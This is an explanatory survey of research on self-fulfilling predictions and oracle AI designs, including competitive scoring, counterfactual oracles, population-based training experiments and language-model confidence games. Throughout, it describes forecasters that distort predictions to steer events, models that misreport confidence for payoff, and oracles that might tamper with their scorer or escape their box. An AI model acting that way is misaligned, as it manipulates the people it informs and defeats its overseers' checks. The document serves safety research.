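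For a weaker student with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the honest forecast is 60%, but the teacher would get the best score by announcing 57.5%, which raises the chance of failure to 61.25%. The softer warning improves the score because it leads the student to study less, and since she is already likely to fail, studying less makes her result more predictable.

Real teachers are rarely scored on their average accuracy over many forecasts. People notice whether the latest prediction came true, so a teacher who predicts failure may look foolish when the frightened student passes, even if the student would have failed without the warning. A teacher who cares about her reputation therefore has a reason to keep quiet. She can protect herself by making the forecast conditional, such as "You will probably pass if you study for three hours a day." The student may also be grateful for a warning that proved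 wrong.

A financial forecast can first fulfil itself and then defeat itself. Suppose a famous investor calls private companies a poor investment. Others sell their stakes, and prices fall. The remaining fund managers have less money, so they finance only their best projects. If ten equally large projects would return 12%, 11%, 10% and so on down to 3%, financing all ten would return 7.5% on average, while financing only the best five would return 10%. The forecast would look right if judged by prices a month later, but might look wrong if judged by returns five years later. The date on which a forecaster is scored therefore affects which kind of influence would improve its score.

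Oesterheld and colleagues model a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the forecast. They show that if each trader has little influence on the price, it settles close to a self-fulfilling forecast, because no single trader can profit much by using the price to change the event.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson combines conditional forecasts with competition. A decision-maker asks what would happen under each available action and then chooses one. If a forecast affects the world only through that choice, it can't change what happens once the choice is fixed.

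But a single forecaster can still manipulate the choice. Hudson uses an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. In a version with two projects, one has a 50% chance of success, the other has a 25% chance, and the decision-maker wants success. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker chooses the better project, and the forecaster's expected score under the logarithmic rule is −0.69. If the forecaster claims that the better project has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker chooses the worse one, so the false forecast is never tested. The forecaster told the truth about the worse project, whose outcome is easier to predict, so its expected score improves to −0.56.

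Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem when there is one forecaster and the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designers don't have to specify which ones are good.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and reward each one with its ordinary score minus the average score of the others. The rewards always add up to zero. For each project, the decision-maker relies on the most favourable forecast any of them gives. If all the forecasters are honest, each expects a reward of zero whichever project goes ahead. Choosing the more predictable project raises all their ordinary scores equally, so none of them gains from that choice.

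Now suppose both forecasters claim that the better project has a 20% chance. The decision-maker chooses the worse one, and both forecasters again expect zero. But either could do better by truthfully forecasting 50%. The decision-maker would then choose the better project, and the truthful forecaster would expect to beat its rival by about 0.22. So if each forecaster pursues only its own payment, they won't keep to the shared lie.

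Hudson proves that with this arrangement, the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium (a situation in which no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report). Hudson also proves that among symmetric rules, only those whose payments add up to zero guarantee this, so honesty of this kind is unlikely to arise by accident.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If they don't, the incentive to steer can return. Suppose one forecaster has studied a project that its rival knows little about, while both understand the alternative equally well. The better-informed forecaster can expect to win only if the decision-maker picks the project it has studied, so it may gain by making that project look attractive. Hudson considers differences in the forecasters' information the main open theoretical question, but finds the problem less worrying when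 both forecasts come from the same model.

The forecasters must also care only about their payments. Two forecasters that both preferred the worse project for some other reason could tell the same lie, and each would still expect a payment of zero. Competition removes only the preference for predictable worlds that the score creates.

The approach also assumes that the listed actions capture the ways in which the forecast could affect the outcome. Hudson's example is a professor who asks about nearby restaurants without saying what he would order. A forecaster could predict that he won't enjoy his lunch, which might lead him to order something cheap and prove the forecast right. He can reduce this influence by describing his options in more detail. Hudson shows that the number of comparisons needn't grow very fast as options are added, since repeatedly halving a list of 1,024 options leaves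 one after ten rounds. Listing the possible reactions of thousands of depositors to a forecast about their bank would be much harder.

Forecasts about rejected actions are also never tested, so the forecasters have little reason to make them accurate. The decision-maker can improve these forecasts by sometimes choosing at random among acceptable actions, without risking a disastrous one.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. When models were trained for their own accuracy, and the training accounted for how forecasts changed the decision, they became accurate about the actions the decision-maker took. Their accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker stopped benefiting from further training. With competitive scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision-maker continued to benefit.

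In another experiment, competitive training reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. In the most effective version, Hudson compared two forecasts from the same model, randomly switching off parts of its network to make them differ. This reduced manipulation faster and by more than removing the reward for influencing the decision. Hudson suggests that this was because the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions during training. The results are encouraging, but the simulated world was tiny and the decision-maker followed a fixed formula.

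Competitive scoring would also be hard to combine with ordinary training on past data, where the forecast cannot affect the outcome. In *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a post about the same project, Hudson doubts that such data alone could teach a model incentives that carry over to situations where its forecasts can affect the outcome.

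## Predictors produced by machine learning

A forecaster that picks whichever answer has the best expected score will sometimes distort the truth to make the world more predictable. Engineers usually train a network on examples rather than program that rule directly, so nobody chooses the network's inner workings or fully understands them. Whether the network uses its forecasts to steer the world depends partly on whether those forecasts could have changed the examples it learned from.

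### Past data, and data that forecasts have changed

Engineers train most networks by gradient descent. The program makes a forecast, a formula measures the error, and the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. In the example of the chain of shops, where announcing p makes the chance of bankruptcy f(p) = 0.1 + 0.7p, the expected squared penalty changes with the forecast at this rate:

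2(p − f(p)) + (1 − 2p)f′(p)

The term before the plus sign, the correction, is how the penalty would change with the forecast if the chance of bankruptcy stayed fixed. The term after it, the influence, is the change that comes from the forecast's effect on that chance. Ordinary training uses only the correction, because it treats each outcome as a recorded fact. At the honest forecast of 1/3, the correction is zero, so training stops there. The influence at that point is about 0.23, so a procedure that included it would keep lowering the forecast until it reached 0%.

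Heitzig makes a similar point about a network combined with a separate search for self-fulfilling forecasts. Training rewards the network only for accuracy, as long as no gradient flows back through the step where the search chooses among those forecasts.

If the engineers use a fixed record, such as the bankruptcies of the past 30 years, the influence term disappears, because nothing the program announces during training can change what happened. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on forecasts that affect events, notes that supervised learning, the standard way of learning from labelled examples, assumes a fixed source of data. But a program can still learn about influence from a fixed record. If the record describes banks that failed after a newspaper questioned their solvency, the program can learn how depositors react to forecasts before they read any of its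 own.

Engineers also retrain many predictors repeatedly after release. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a two-step loop in which engineers fit a model to the current data, and releasing the model changes the data. Let D(θ) be the data that people would collect after releasing a model with internal settings θ. In each round, the engineers choose the settings with the smallest average error on D(θₜ), the data that the present model has helped produce. If the loop settles, it therefore settles on a stable forecast, like 1/3 for the shops, and not on the optimal one.

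Retraining can do harm even when a program doesn't choose its predictions for their effects. Suppose a hospital's program warns that patients with a certain symptom are likely to get worse, so doctors treat them early and most recover. A new version trained on these records may classify the symptom as harmless, and patients may suffer if doctors then stop treating it early. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a paper on detecting such effects, cites a finding that naive retraining can make models worse when their predictions change outcomes.

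### The Predict-O-Matic and the routes to steering

Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, explored these possibilities in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story about a prediction machine that learns by something like gradient descent. Soon afterwards, John Maxwell proposed a supposedly safer version in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) and offered $100 for a good account of what could go wrong with it. Demski replied with a list of possible problems.

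The machine might make self-fulfilling forecasts without favouring any of them, or it might favour those with the smallest error. It might also upset expectations that people already share. For example, money has value because everyone expects it to keep its value, so a trusted forecast that a currency will collapse could cause the collapse. The machine might also stop being myopic, meaning it would accept a worse score on one question to get better scores later. Demski added that it could learn to do this without planning to. He also mentioned "inner misalignment", in which training produces a program that predicts well but has aims of its own.

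In one of Demski's examples, the machine makes no choices. A person often asks it what they will do, and tends to do what it says. Suppose a man asks an app each month how likely he is to walk to work on a given day. After a forecast of p, he walks on a share p + 0.8p(1 − p)(2p − 1) of days, because he takes a confident forecast as encouragement. The app uses last month's share as its next forecast. If the first forecast is 60%, the share in successive months is 64%, 69%, 75%, 83%, 90% and 96%, so the man becomes steadily more predictable. Demski describes the person and the machine as together performing an optimisation.

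The app does not favor forecasts that make people easier to predict. If a different man walks on a share 0.2 + 0.6p of days when the forecast is p, the same app's forecast moves from 60% to 56%, then 54%, and eventually 50%, where his walks are hardest to predict. An app that chose its forecasts to get the best score would forecast 0% or 100%, since either would bring an expected squared penalty of 0.20, compared with 0.25 at 50%.

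Demski warned that the boundary is unclear. A capable machine might predict the whole sequence of forecasts and output the final one immediately, so the search for a fixed point would happen inside the machine.

Hudson lists four ways in which a forecaster could come to exploit its influence even if engineers never run a gradient through the effects of its forecasts. They differ in whether past data alone could be enough:

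| Route | How it could lead to steering | Could it follow from past data alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal search | The program compares possible forecasts by their expected scores | Yes, if training happens to produce such a search |
| Selection between programs | Engineers or customers keep the versions that score best in use | No, the forecasts must already have had effects |
| Generalisation | A rule that gave honest forecasts on old data gives different ones when forecasts have effects | Yes |
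| Training without gradients | The method may reward the effects of forecasts | Depends on the method |

Selection can favor programs that make self-fulfilling predictions, even if no program plans ahead or compares the consequences of different predictions. Suppose ten companies sell economic forecasts made by programs, and each year customers abandon the least accurate. If some of the programs habitually produce figures that frighten or reassure people into proving them right, those programs will tend to survive.

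### Whether a predictor recognises itself

Maxwell proposed that a Predict-O-Matic would by default be a "dualist". Its model of the world might contain a machine called the Predict-O-Matic that seems to make accurate forecasts, but it would treat this machine like any other object. He thought engineers would have to add special code, an "ego", to make the program identify itself with the machine. The predictor in the bank example is a dualist in this sense, because it estimates what a certain computer will publish without recognising the computer as itself.

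Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected that training favours simple programs. A program that has to model itself would be simpler if it used the same machinery to make forecasts and to describe the Predict-O-Matic, because otherwise it would contain the details of its own method twice. Hubinger thought this shared use was the ego that Maxwell expected engineers to have to add.

Maxwell answered that a program doesn't automatically know anything about itself, just as people don't learn how brains work by having one. A file-compression program, for example, doesn't compress its own source code especially well. Hubinger replied that people do have good models of themselves, even if they know nothing about neurons. He also pointed out that in a network such as GPT-2, an early language model, nearly everything about how it makes predictions comes from training, so a duplicate would take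 up significant resources. They did not reach agreement.

Hubinger's argument shows why a program might reuse its own machinery to predict what the Predict-O-Matic will say. The program would need to take another step to recognise that the forecast it is preparing is the one people will read. Maxwell compared a program that hasn't taken this step to someone who sees staplers around an office and assumes they all work the same way, without suspecting that there is only one stapler and that it keeps moving.

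Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought the outcome would depend on how the program was trained. If a program's forecasts affect the data used to judge it, a version that happens to recognise itself and find self-fulfilling forecasts will be more accurate, so training will favour that version. If engineers train the program only on data it can't affect and then stop training it, he thought it probably wouldn't behave this way.

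Maxwell doubted that the program could benefit from information about its own influence, since its forecast isn't available until it has finished computing it. But the program could solve p = f(p) without having the answer in advance, like the Predictor in the bank example, and Demski thought it might be able to predict most of its answer beforehand. Finnveden's argument therefore seems right for a program that keeps learning from the results of its own forecasts. It explains how such a program could learn to find forecasts that come true, but not why it would select one such forecast over another.

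### Imitating a predictor that is always right

Maxwell later found a problem with his own proposal. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, he considers a machine that has no concept of itself but has learned that some predictor is always right. That predictor could be a rival, or the machine itself seen from the outside.

Suppose the machine is predicting how many people will come to a festival. It predicts that the organisers will consult the reliable predictor and publish its answer, and that if they publish n, 2,000 + n/2 people will come. If the predictor says 1,000, then 2,500 people come, which contradicts the predictor's perfect record, so the machine revises the scenario. A forecast of 2,500 fails too, because it leads to 3,250 visitors. Only 4,000 is consistent, so the machine arrives at a self-fulfilling forecast without considering the effects of its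 own output.

This way of reasoning can also favour some self-fulfilling forecasts over others. Suppose the reliable predictor will announce either "run" or "no run" for a bank, and the machine initially considers the two equally likely. An announcement of "run" would come true 95% of the time, but "no run" would come true only 60% of the time, because the depositors are nervous. If the machine now assumes that the predictor will be right, the probability that it announces "run" rises to 0.475/0.775, or about 61%. A machine that always prints the most probable announcement would therefore print "run" every time.

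If the reliable predictor is the machine itself, the machine is choosing an announcement because of how well the announcement would fit its consequences. This is close to the implicit goal that Muehlhauser described in 2012. It doesn't require anyone to reward the machine for influencing people, but it does require the mistake of treating a predictor's good record as evidence about what it will say, without considering what causes it to say it. Heitzig avoids this mistake by treating each announcement as an intervention and calculating what would happen if somebody simply set the forecast to a given value.

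Maxwell admitted in the comments that his machine would not always find a fixed point. Changing the forecast to match the outcome may change the outcome again, so the whole story may be no more plausible than before. He still expected a good search to end at a self-fulfilling forecast, because a story containing one would be among the most plausible.

He described two other ways a machine could move toward a self-fulfilling forecast without being self-aware. It might simulate a machine that simulates another, and so on, until the innermost one runs out of computing power and crashes. The next one out then forecasts a world without a forecast, the one after that forecasts how the world would react to that forecast, and so on. In the world war example, where f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, successive layers would produce 10%, 18%, 24.4% and 29.5%, moving toward the self-fulfilling forecast of 50%. Operators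 could cause the same sequence by asking a question repeatedly and letting the machine see its previous answers. The machine doesn't select the self-fulfilling forecast for its consequences in either case. Maxwell suggested asking the machine to assume that people will ignore its forecasts and those of any similar machine.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested whether a change in the training method can lead a learner to exploit its influence on its own future data. They call an incentive "present" if exploiting it would improve the learner's score. They call it "revealed" if the learner would, with enough capacity and training, learn to exploit it more often than by chance, and "hidden" otherwise.

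In one of their tests, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best honest forecast for each is zero. But if the learner's forecast for one number exceeds 0.5, the other will be exactly zero at the next step, and therefore perfectly predictable. Raising the forecast to that level adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on the first number at the current step.

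The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learner to count only the present reward, so a myopic learner should defect. Cooperation is a failure because it means the learner has begun to give up present reward for a larger reward later.

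Under ordinary training, learners almost never failed either test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and makes small random changes to the training settings. The tasks and scoring stayed the same, but learners now often failed, especially when the population was large and the intervals were short.

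Krueger and colleagues suggest two causes, one of which is that selection may reward performance over a longer period than each learner's own training does. To test this, they replaced population-based training with an outer procedure that maximised the total reward over several rounds. The learners again cooperated, but not when the procedure counted only one round.

The other cause is a correlation between a learner's habits and its circumstances. A learner that usually cooperates has usually just cooperated, so its rewards look good, while one that usually defects keeps getting the results of its earlier defections. This can mislead even a learner that isn't part of a population. With Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each move from experience, 10 of 30 learners came to cooperate most of the time. These failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, but they occurred only when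 the researchers had arranged particular starting conditions. Otherwise, the learners always came to defect.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that sacrifices reward now benefits whichever learner takes its place, so selection no longer favours the sacrifice. Swapping reduced failures nearly to the level of ordinary training and eliminated them in the Q-learning experiments. But with only 10 learners and selection at every step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

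Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of users and ten types of articles. A small network predicted which article each user would click, and that article appeared at the top. Seeing an article increased that type of user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The network could therefore improve its accuracy by learning about its users or by ending up with users who were easier to predict.

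In 20 matched trials with 20 networks each, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Interests changed more overall. The extra change appeared only among networks with more than 60% accuracy; below that level, population-based training caused less change. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually dominated the service.

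Context swapping did not help here. The copies of the news service developed different audiences, so moving a network from one copy to another changed its task. Krueger and colleagues concluded that the method was unsuitable for this setting.

The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so the trials can't show how strong it is in reality. The unit tests also don't show a machine that plans. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single number determines how often the learner defects, so it can't picture the future or compare outcomes. The selection procedure produced the behaviour that planning would have produced. This makes the result more relevant to ordinary engineering, since a company that releases several forecasters and keeps the one with the best record would be doing something similar. Instructing a learner to maximise only its present score is not enough to make it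 myopic if something else selects it for later scores.

In Hudson's small simulation of a decision-maker, manipulation reinforced itself once training rewarded it. If a model's forecast about an action is badly wrong, the gradient pushes the model to keep the decision-maker from choosing that action, and discourages corrections that would make the choice more likely. Training the models on historical data first made no major difference, which suggests that honest prediction learned from past data may not survive later training that rewards influence.

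### What past data leave undecided

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein consider an oracle trained entirely on past data. Many programs could fit such data equally well and still behave differently in use. Their ideal is a "consequence-blind" oracle, which ignores every connection between its forecast and the world it is forecasting. They think full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default and know of no training method that makes it more likely.

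Hudson and Treutlein first ask whether the program has learned to predict what will happen or what would happen if it announced nothing. If it learned from storms for which nobody published a forecast, these two questions always had the same answer in training. In the town with the bottled water, the answers differ. A program that predicts what would happen without an announcement might announce 30%, while one that predicts what will actually happen would announce 10% or 90%. Hudson and Treutlein consider it unclear which of these programs training would produce.

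An oracle that predicts an imaginary world may still be unsafe. Someone who explains whether Harry Potter could beat Superman is describing a fictional fight, but may choose the answer to impress friends. Similarly, an oracle could describe a world that contains no forecasts, but choose the description for its effect on real readers.

Past data also don't determine whether the oracle is myopic. Suppose it scores 0.9 points for accuracy on each question and has an error of 0.1. Over a fixed list of 100 questions, a program that maximises total accuracy would give the same answers as one that minimises total error. Once people can decide how many questions to ask, maximising accuracy favours provoking many easy questions, while minimising error favours getting people to stop asking. Hudson and Treutlein find it plausible that many training methods produce myopia by default, provided that forecasts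 don't affect later questions or their outcomes, but they say that nobody can currently guarantee myopia or test for it.

A myopic oracle might still manipulate the event it is forecasting. If forecasts of 80% and 30% would both be self-fulfilling, an oracle that maximises its expected score would choose 80%, while one that only reports its estimated probabilities would have no reason to prefer either.

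Hudson and Treutlein argue that training that favours simple programs should favour the honest oracle over one that maximises its score. Both programs have to estimate the probabilities, but the one that maximises its score then has to calculate what to announce, and on past data this extra calculation never improves the result. If they are right, training on past data wouldn't naturally produce a forecaster that makes the world more predictable. They offer no experiment to support this, and even the honest oracle needs some way to decide between two correct answers.

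Training also leaves it ambiguous whether an oracle aims to make the best forecast it can at the time or to have its forecast turn out right. Suppose it predicts on Monday that a minister will resign by Friday, and on Wednesday the minister asks it for advice. An oracle with the second aim has a reason to recommend resignation. The training data contained no opportunities to influence an outcome after predicting it, so both aims fit the data equally well.

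A remaining question is whether an oracle considers implications of its answer that the answer doesn't cause. Suppose two offices run identical copies of an oracle. Each copy could word its answer to make the other office's question easier, which would lower its own score by 1 point and raise the other copy's by 3. If a copy considers only what its answer causes, it will refuse, because cooperating would lower its score. If it also treats its choice as evidence of what the other copy will choose, it will cooperate, because it expects to lose 1 point and gain 3. Copies that reason this way could manipulate events together even if each one's only goal is its present score.

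Hudson and Treutlein hope that training will by default produce oracles that count only causal effects, since the recorded outcomes don't depend on what an oracle announces. But they point out that a clever oracle of the other kind would give the same answers during training and behave differently only when it would gain from doing so.

Training on past data somewhat discourages steering. A program that sometimes distorted its forecasts to influence events would make extra errors on past data without changing any outcome, so gradient descent would weaken whatever caused the distortions. Training would not correct a program that distorted its forecasts only in real use. The same is true of a program that printed nonsense only in real use, yet nobody expects training to produce one. Anyone who predicts steering in particular has to explain why it is the more natural way for a good predictor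 to generalise.

One explanation is that a very general predictor already manages its own calculations in whatever way improves its accuracy, and might start to manage the people who read its forecasts for the same purpose. That is possible, but as in the reply to Gwern, a program can manage its calculations well without considering its readers.

### Tests on language models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge fixed collection of past text. They usually then train it further by rewarding good answers, so arguments about predictors of past data apply only to the first stage of training.

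*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) tested how myopic such training makes a model's calculations. At one token, a model might compute information that is useful only for later tokens, which the paper calls "pre-caching". Alternatively, the calculations that best predict the present token might also happen to help with later ones. A model learned to pre-cache on an artificial task designed to require it. On ordinary language, the evidence favoured the second possibility, especially for smaller models, but pre-caching became more important as models grew.

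Training a model to predict the next token doesn't ensure that all its calculations help predict that token. But pre-caching, in which the model computes information useful for later tokens, only prepares it to predict text that is already fixed, which is different from changing the text to make it easier to predict.

No published test appears to have measured whether language models used as forecasters favour self-fulfilling answers. No one seems to have run Krueger and colleagues' tests on language models either. Experiments from 2026 on games of advice and delegation come closest.

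*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) gave eight language models the role of an adviser who knows a number and wants the listener to believe a somewhat higher one. In the classic theory of this game, such an adviser does best by revealing only a range. Over 39,569 calls, the models instead tended to announce the true number plus their bias, which a listener who knows the bias can subtract. When told how many ranges the theory predicts, models trained to reason could work out the exact ranges, while the other models never did. The strongest model did so in 84% to 99% of its messages.

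The reasoning models therefore had the strategic skill but did not use it unprompted. According to the paper, vagueness would not have helped the models in this setup, so the results don't show how they would behave if it did.

Models behaved less honestly in *The Confidence Game* (2026), which studies when people should delegate tasks to an AI. The researchers told a model its true chance of completing each task and let it choose how confident to appear. It reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, where its true chance was low. It did so about 72% of the time on average in situations where the theory predicts that it always would. When the model estimated that one of the two possible reports had a higher payoff, it chose that report 95% of the time.

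This is clear evidence that a language model can choose which probability to report based on the effect the report will have. But the game gave the model payoffs to pursue, and its reported confidence affected who did the task, not whether a forecast event would occur. The experiment doesn't show that training a model to predict accurately gives it a goal to pursue through its reports.

Researchers could test that more directly by describing an event with two self-fulfilling forecasts, such as 10% and 30%, and asking a model to publish one. A model that favors predictable outcomes would choose 10%. To check that it wasn't just choosing the lower number, they could ask for the chance that the event will not happen, which changes the options to 90% and 70%. They would also need to compare models trained only on past text with models retrained on the results of their own published forecasts,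 because a model that only understands the puzzle might answer it differently from one that has learned to use its influence to improve its score.

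## The counterfactual oracle, scored only on answers nobody reads

Past data cannot show how a predictor will behave once people act on its forecasts. A counterfactual oracle keeps learning while it is in use, but only from answers that nobody has read. It describes what would happen if its answer stayed hidden.

### Forecasting a day of silence

A commenter on Muehlhauser's 2012 post proposed giving a Predictor a quantum random number generator, so that on rare occasions it would print "no predictions today, run me again tomorrow". On every other day, it would forecast what happens if it prints that message. In the bottled water example, it would give the chance that the water sells out when shoppers hear no forecast. The forecast then no longer depends on itself, so it has only one correct value.

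roystgnr, who had raised the danger in 2011, admitted that this solution had never occurred to him. But he doubted that one silent day would be enough, since a slide towards war can take years. The proposer answered that users could ask only about events before the next run, such as tomorrow's share prices.

Another difficulty is that people who read "run me again tomorrow" will run the Predictor again the next day. The silent day then leads to a forecast, and the loop returns. Someone suggested a stricter version in which the Predictor occasionally deletes its own code, so owners who still want an answer have to build a new Predictor with a different algorithm. A Predictor that doesn't recognise itself in its model of the world also can't apply an instruction to assume its own silence.

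### Paying only for hidden answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) relied on the oracle's reward rather than its instructions, scoring it only on answers nobody reads. They assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that escaping would bring it the highest possible reward, and that at least one answer it could give would persuade people to release it. An ordinary oracle that maximises its reward would give that answer. If its owners always switched it off before reading anything, it would gain nothing by escaping, but it would also have no reason to answer correctly.

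In their design, each episode runs as follows:

1. The owners ask about some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle produces an answer, o.
3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Hiding it is an "erasure event", E.
4. If there is no erasure, the owners shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits until F is known and pays the oracle a score, S(F, o).

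The reward is therefore R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule for quantities, so the forecaster gets the highest score on average by reporting its own expected value for the quantity.

Let m be the average value of F after an erasure. Nobody has read o in that case, so neither m nor the spread of F around it depends on o. With a squared penalty, the expected reward is:

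−P(E) × [(o − m)² + V]

Here V is the variance of F after an erasure, which measures how unpredictable F is. The oracle can reduce only the term (o − m)², so its best answer is m. Unlike the forecaster rewarded for accuracy, it cannot gain by making the world more predictable.

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove this for every scoring rule of the form S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where g is a smooth, strictly convex curve (one that bends upwards everywhere). After an erasure, the average score is g(o) + (m − o)g′(o), which is the height, at m, of the straight line that touches the curve at o. That line lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so the score is highest when o = m.

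The owners can get a long answer by asking many questions at once and adding up the scores. They can also ask for the most likely outcome together with its probability. If the scoring rule is chosen so that an honest report scores higher on average when the outcome is more probable, the oracle will name the most probable one.

The automatic system has to be able to score the answers. If a doctor asks whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment after an erasure, or the oracle has no incentive to answer correctly. The proof also requires that the oracle cannot affect the random draw. With a squared penalty, zero is the best possible reward, so an oracle that could prevent erasures would do so.

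### An example with a 1% erasure rate

Suppose a newspaper asks an oracle how likely the chain of shops is to go bankrupt, and hides 1% of the oracle's answers. As before, publishing a forecast of p makes the chance of bankruptcy 0.1 + 0.7p. If the newspaper publishes nothing, the chance is 20%.

| Forecast | Chance if the newspaper publishes it | Chance after an erasure | Penalty after an erasure | Expected penalty overall |
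|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20% | 0.200 | 0.00200 |
| 20% | 24% | 20% | 0.160 | 0.00160 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 20% | 0.178 | 0.00178 |
| 100% | 80% | 20% | 0.800 | 0.00800 |

The oracle's best forecast is 20%, the true chance if nobody reads it. Announcing 0% would still protect the shops in the 99% of cases where the newspaper publishes the forecast, but the oracle's reward in those cases is zero whatever happens to the shops, so it gains nothing by influencing readers.

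The forecast is wrong for the people who read it, because publishing 20% raises the chance to 24%. Publishing a forecast can also do damage that the oracle had no incentive to cause. If rumours have already raised the chance of a bank run to 55%, an honest oracle will report 55%, and depositors who read this may rush to the bank and make a run almost certain.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Without a published forecast, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. With one, each earned 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network learned only from episodes in which its forecast was erased. Its error fell to zero on those episodes but not on published forecasts, where even a perfectly trained network would have a mean squared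 error of about 19, since each company would earn 30% more than the forecast. For the company that would have earned 6, the only self-fulfilling forecast was 10.5, and training never rewarded the network for finding it.

The erasure rate determines how fast the oracle can learn, but not which answer is best. A newspaper that asks 100 questions a day would need about 1,000 days to collect 1,000 scored answers at a rate of 1%. At 10%, it would need 100 days, but its readers would lose one answer in ten. Answers to questions about next year can't be scored until a year later, which delays learning further.

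Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposed a version in which people see every answer. The oracle plans in an imaginary world where people always see a blank screen, then displays its chosen answer in the real world. It is harder for this oracle to learn what would happen in the imaginary world, because the real record contains no blank screens. Holtman suggests that it could learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would. In this framework, Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures are experiments that supply the missing data.

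### Incentive without ability

A causal influence diagram shows a decision as boxes joined by arrows from causes to effects. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew one for a question-answering system. An arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and react. Another arrow runs from the state of the world to the reward, because events determine whether the answer was correct.

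Everitt and colleagues say a system has an "intervention incentive" on some part of the diagram if it could expect a higher reward by controlling that part. They prove that a diagram permits such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from that part to the reward, after one removes any information that is useless for the decision. To act on the incentive, the system also needs a chain of arrows that starts at its answer and leads to that part.

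| System | Can the answer change the world? | Can the world change the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer read | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer erased | No | Yes |

When people read the counterfactual oracle's answer, it could influence the world but has no incentive to, because its reward is fixed at zero. After an erasure, it does have an incentive, but nobody reads the answer. The oracle doesn't need to know which case it is in, because it can't gain by influencing people in either.

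*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the counterfactual oracle with a twin network, a diagram that contains both the real world, where people read the answer, and a copy where nobody does. The reward depends only on the copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the real world.

These conclusions depend on the diagram including every relevant arrow. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues mention that somebody made *Super Mario* run arbitrary code by choosing the right sequence of moves. Few people would have drawn an arrow from a player's moves to the program that keeps the score. Similarly, an oracle that found a way to tamper with its automatic scorer would have an incentive to do so.

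### Random selection of training episodes

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, described the design in machine learning terms. When an erasure occurs, the current episode becomes a training example. The correct answer, or label, comes from a process that the oracle's output cannot affect, and a simple formula measures how far the output is from the label. Training never stops, so the oracle can adapt as the world changes.

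Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described the same procedure in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The draw takes place after the system has answered, so a system that can't predict the draw can't behave well on training examples and differently on the rest.

Past data can leave it unclear whether a program predicts what will happen or what would happen if it announced nothing. Random erasures remove this ambiguity because the two kinds of program then give different answers during training. A program that predicts what usually follows a published forecast will give 33.3% for the shops, but bankruptcies occur in 20% of the erased episodes, so training will correct it.

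Other ambiguities remain. In the discussion under Dai's post, Alex Turner, another researcher, objected that a physical machine computes the score, and that machine is part of the world the oracle might influence. Dai first thought the simple distance formula made this risk small. The discussion then led him to distinguish three programs that training might produce:

- One minimises the number that the scoring machine reports, so it would tamper with the machine if it could.
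- One minimises the real distance between its answer and the label. It has no use for a false score, but might break out of its box to change the label.
- One minimises that distance while treating the label as something it can't influence, even if it could.

All three behave identically as long as nobody tampers with anything, so training cannot distinguish them. The oracle's owners need the last one, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent". Hudson and Treutlein argue that training favours simple programs, which gives some hope that it would produce this one, since planning to tamper takes extra calculation that never improves the score in untampered episodes.

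Dai also objected to Armstrong and O'Rourke's claim that their designs are safe. An oracle might correctly predict that a hostile government or AI will take control of its training labels, and give the answers that the new controller would reward. If it can predict people only roughly, its approximation of them might be a human-like agent with different values. Hiding the oracle's answers doesn't reduce these dangers, because they come from what it predicts or computes.

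### Asking again, and asking somebody else

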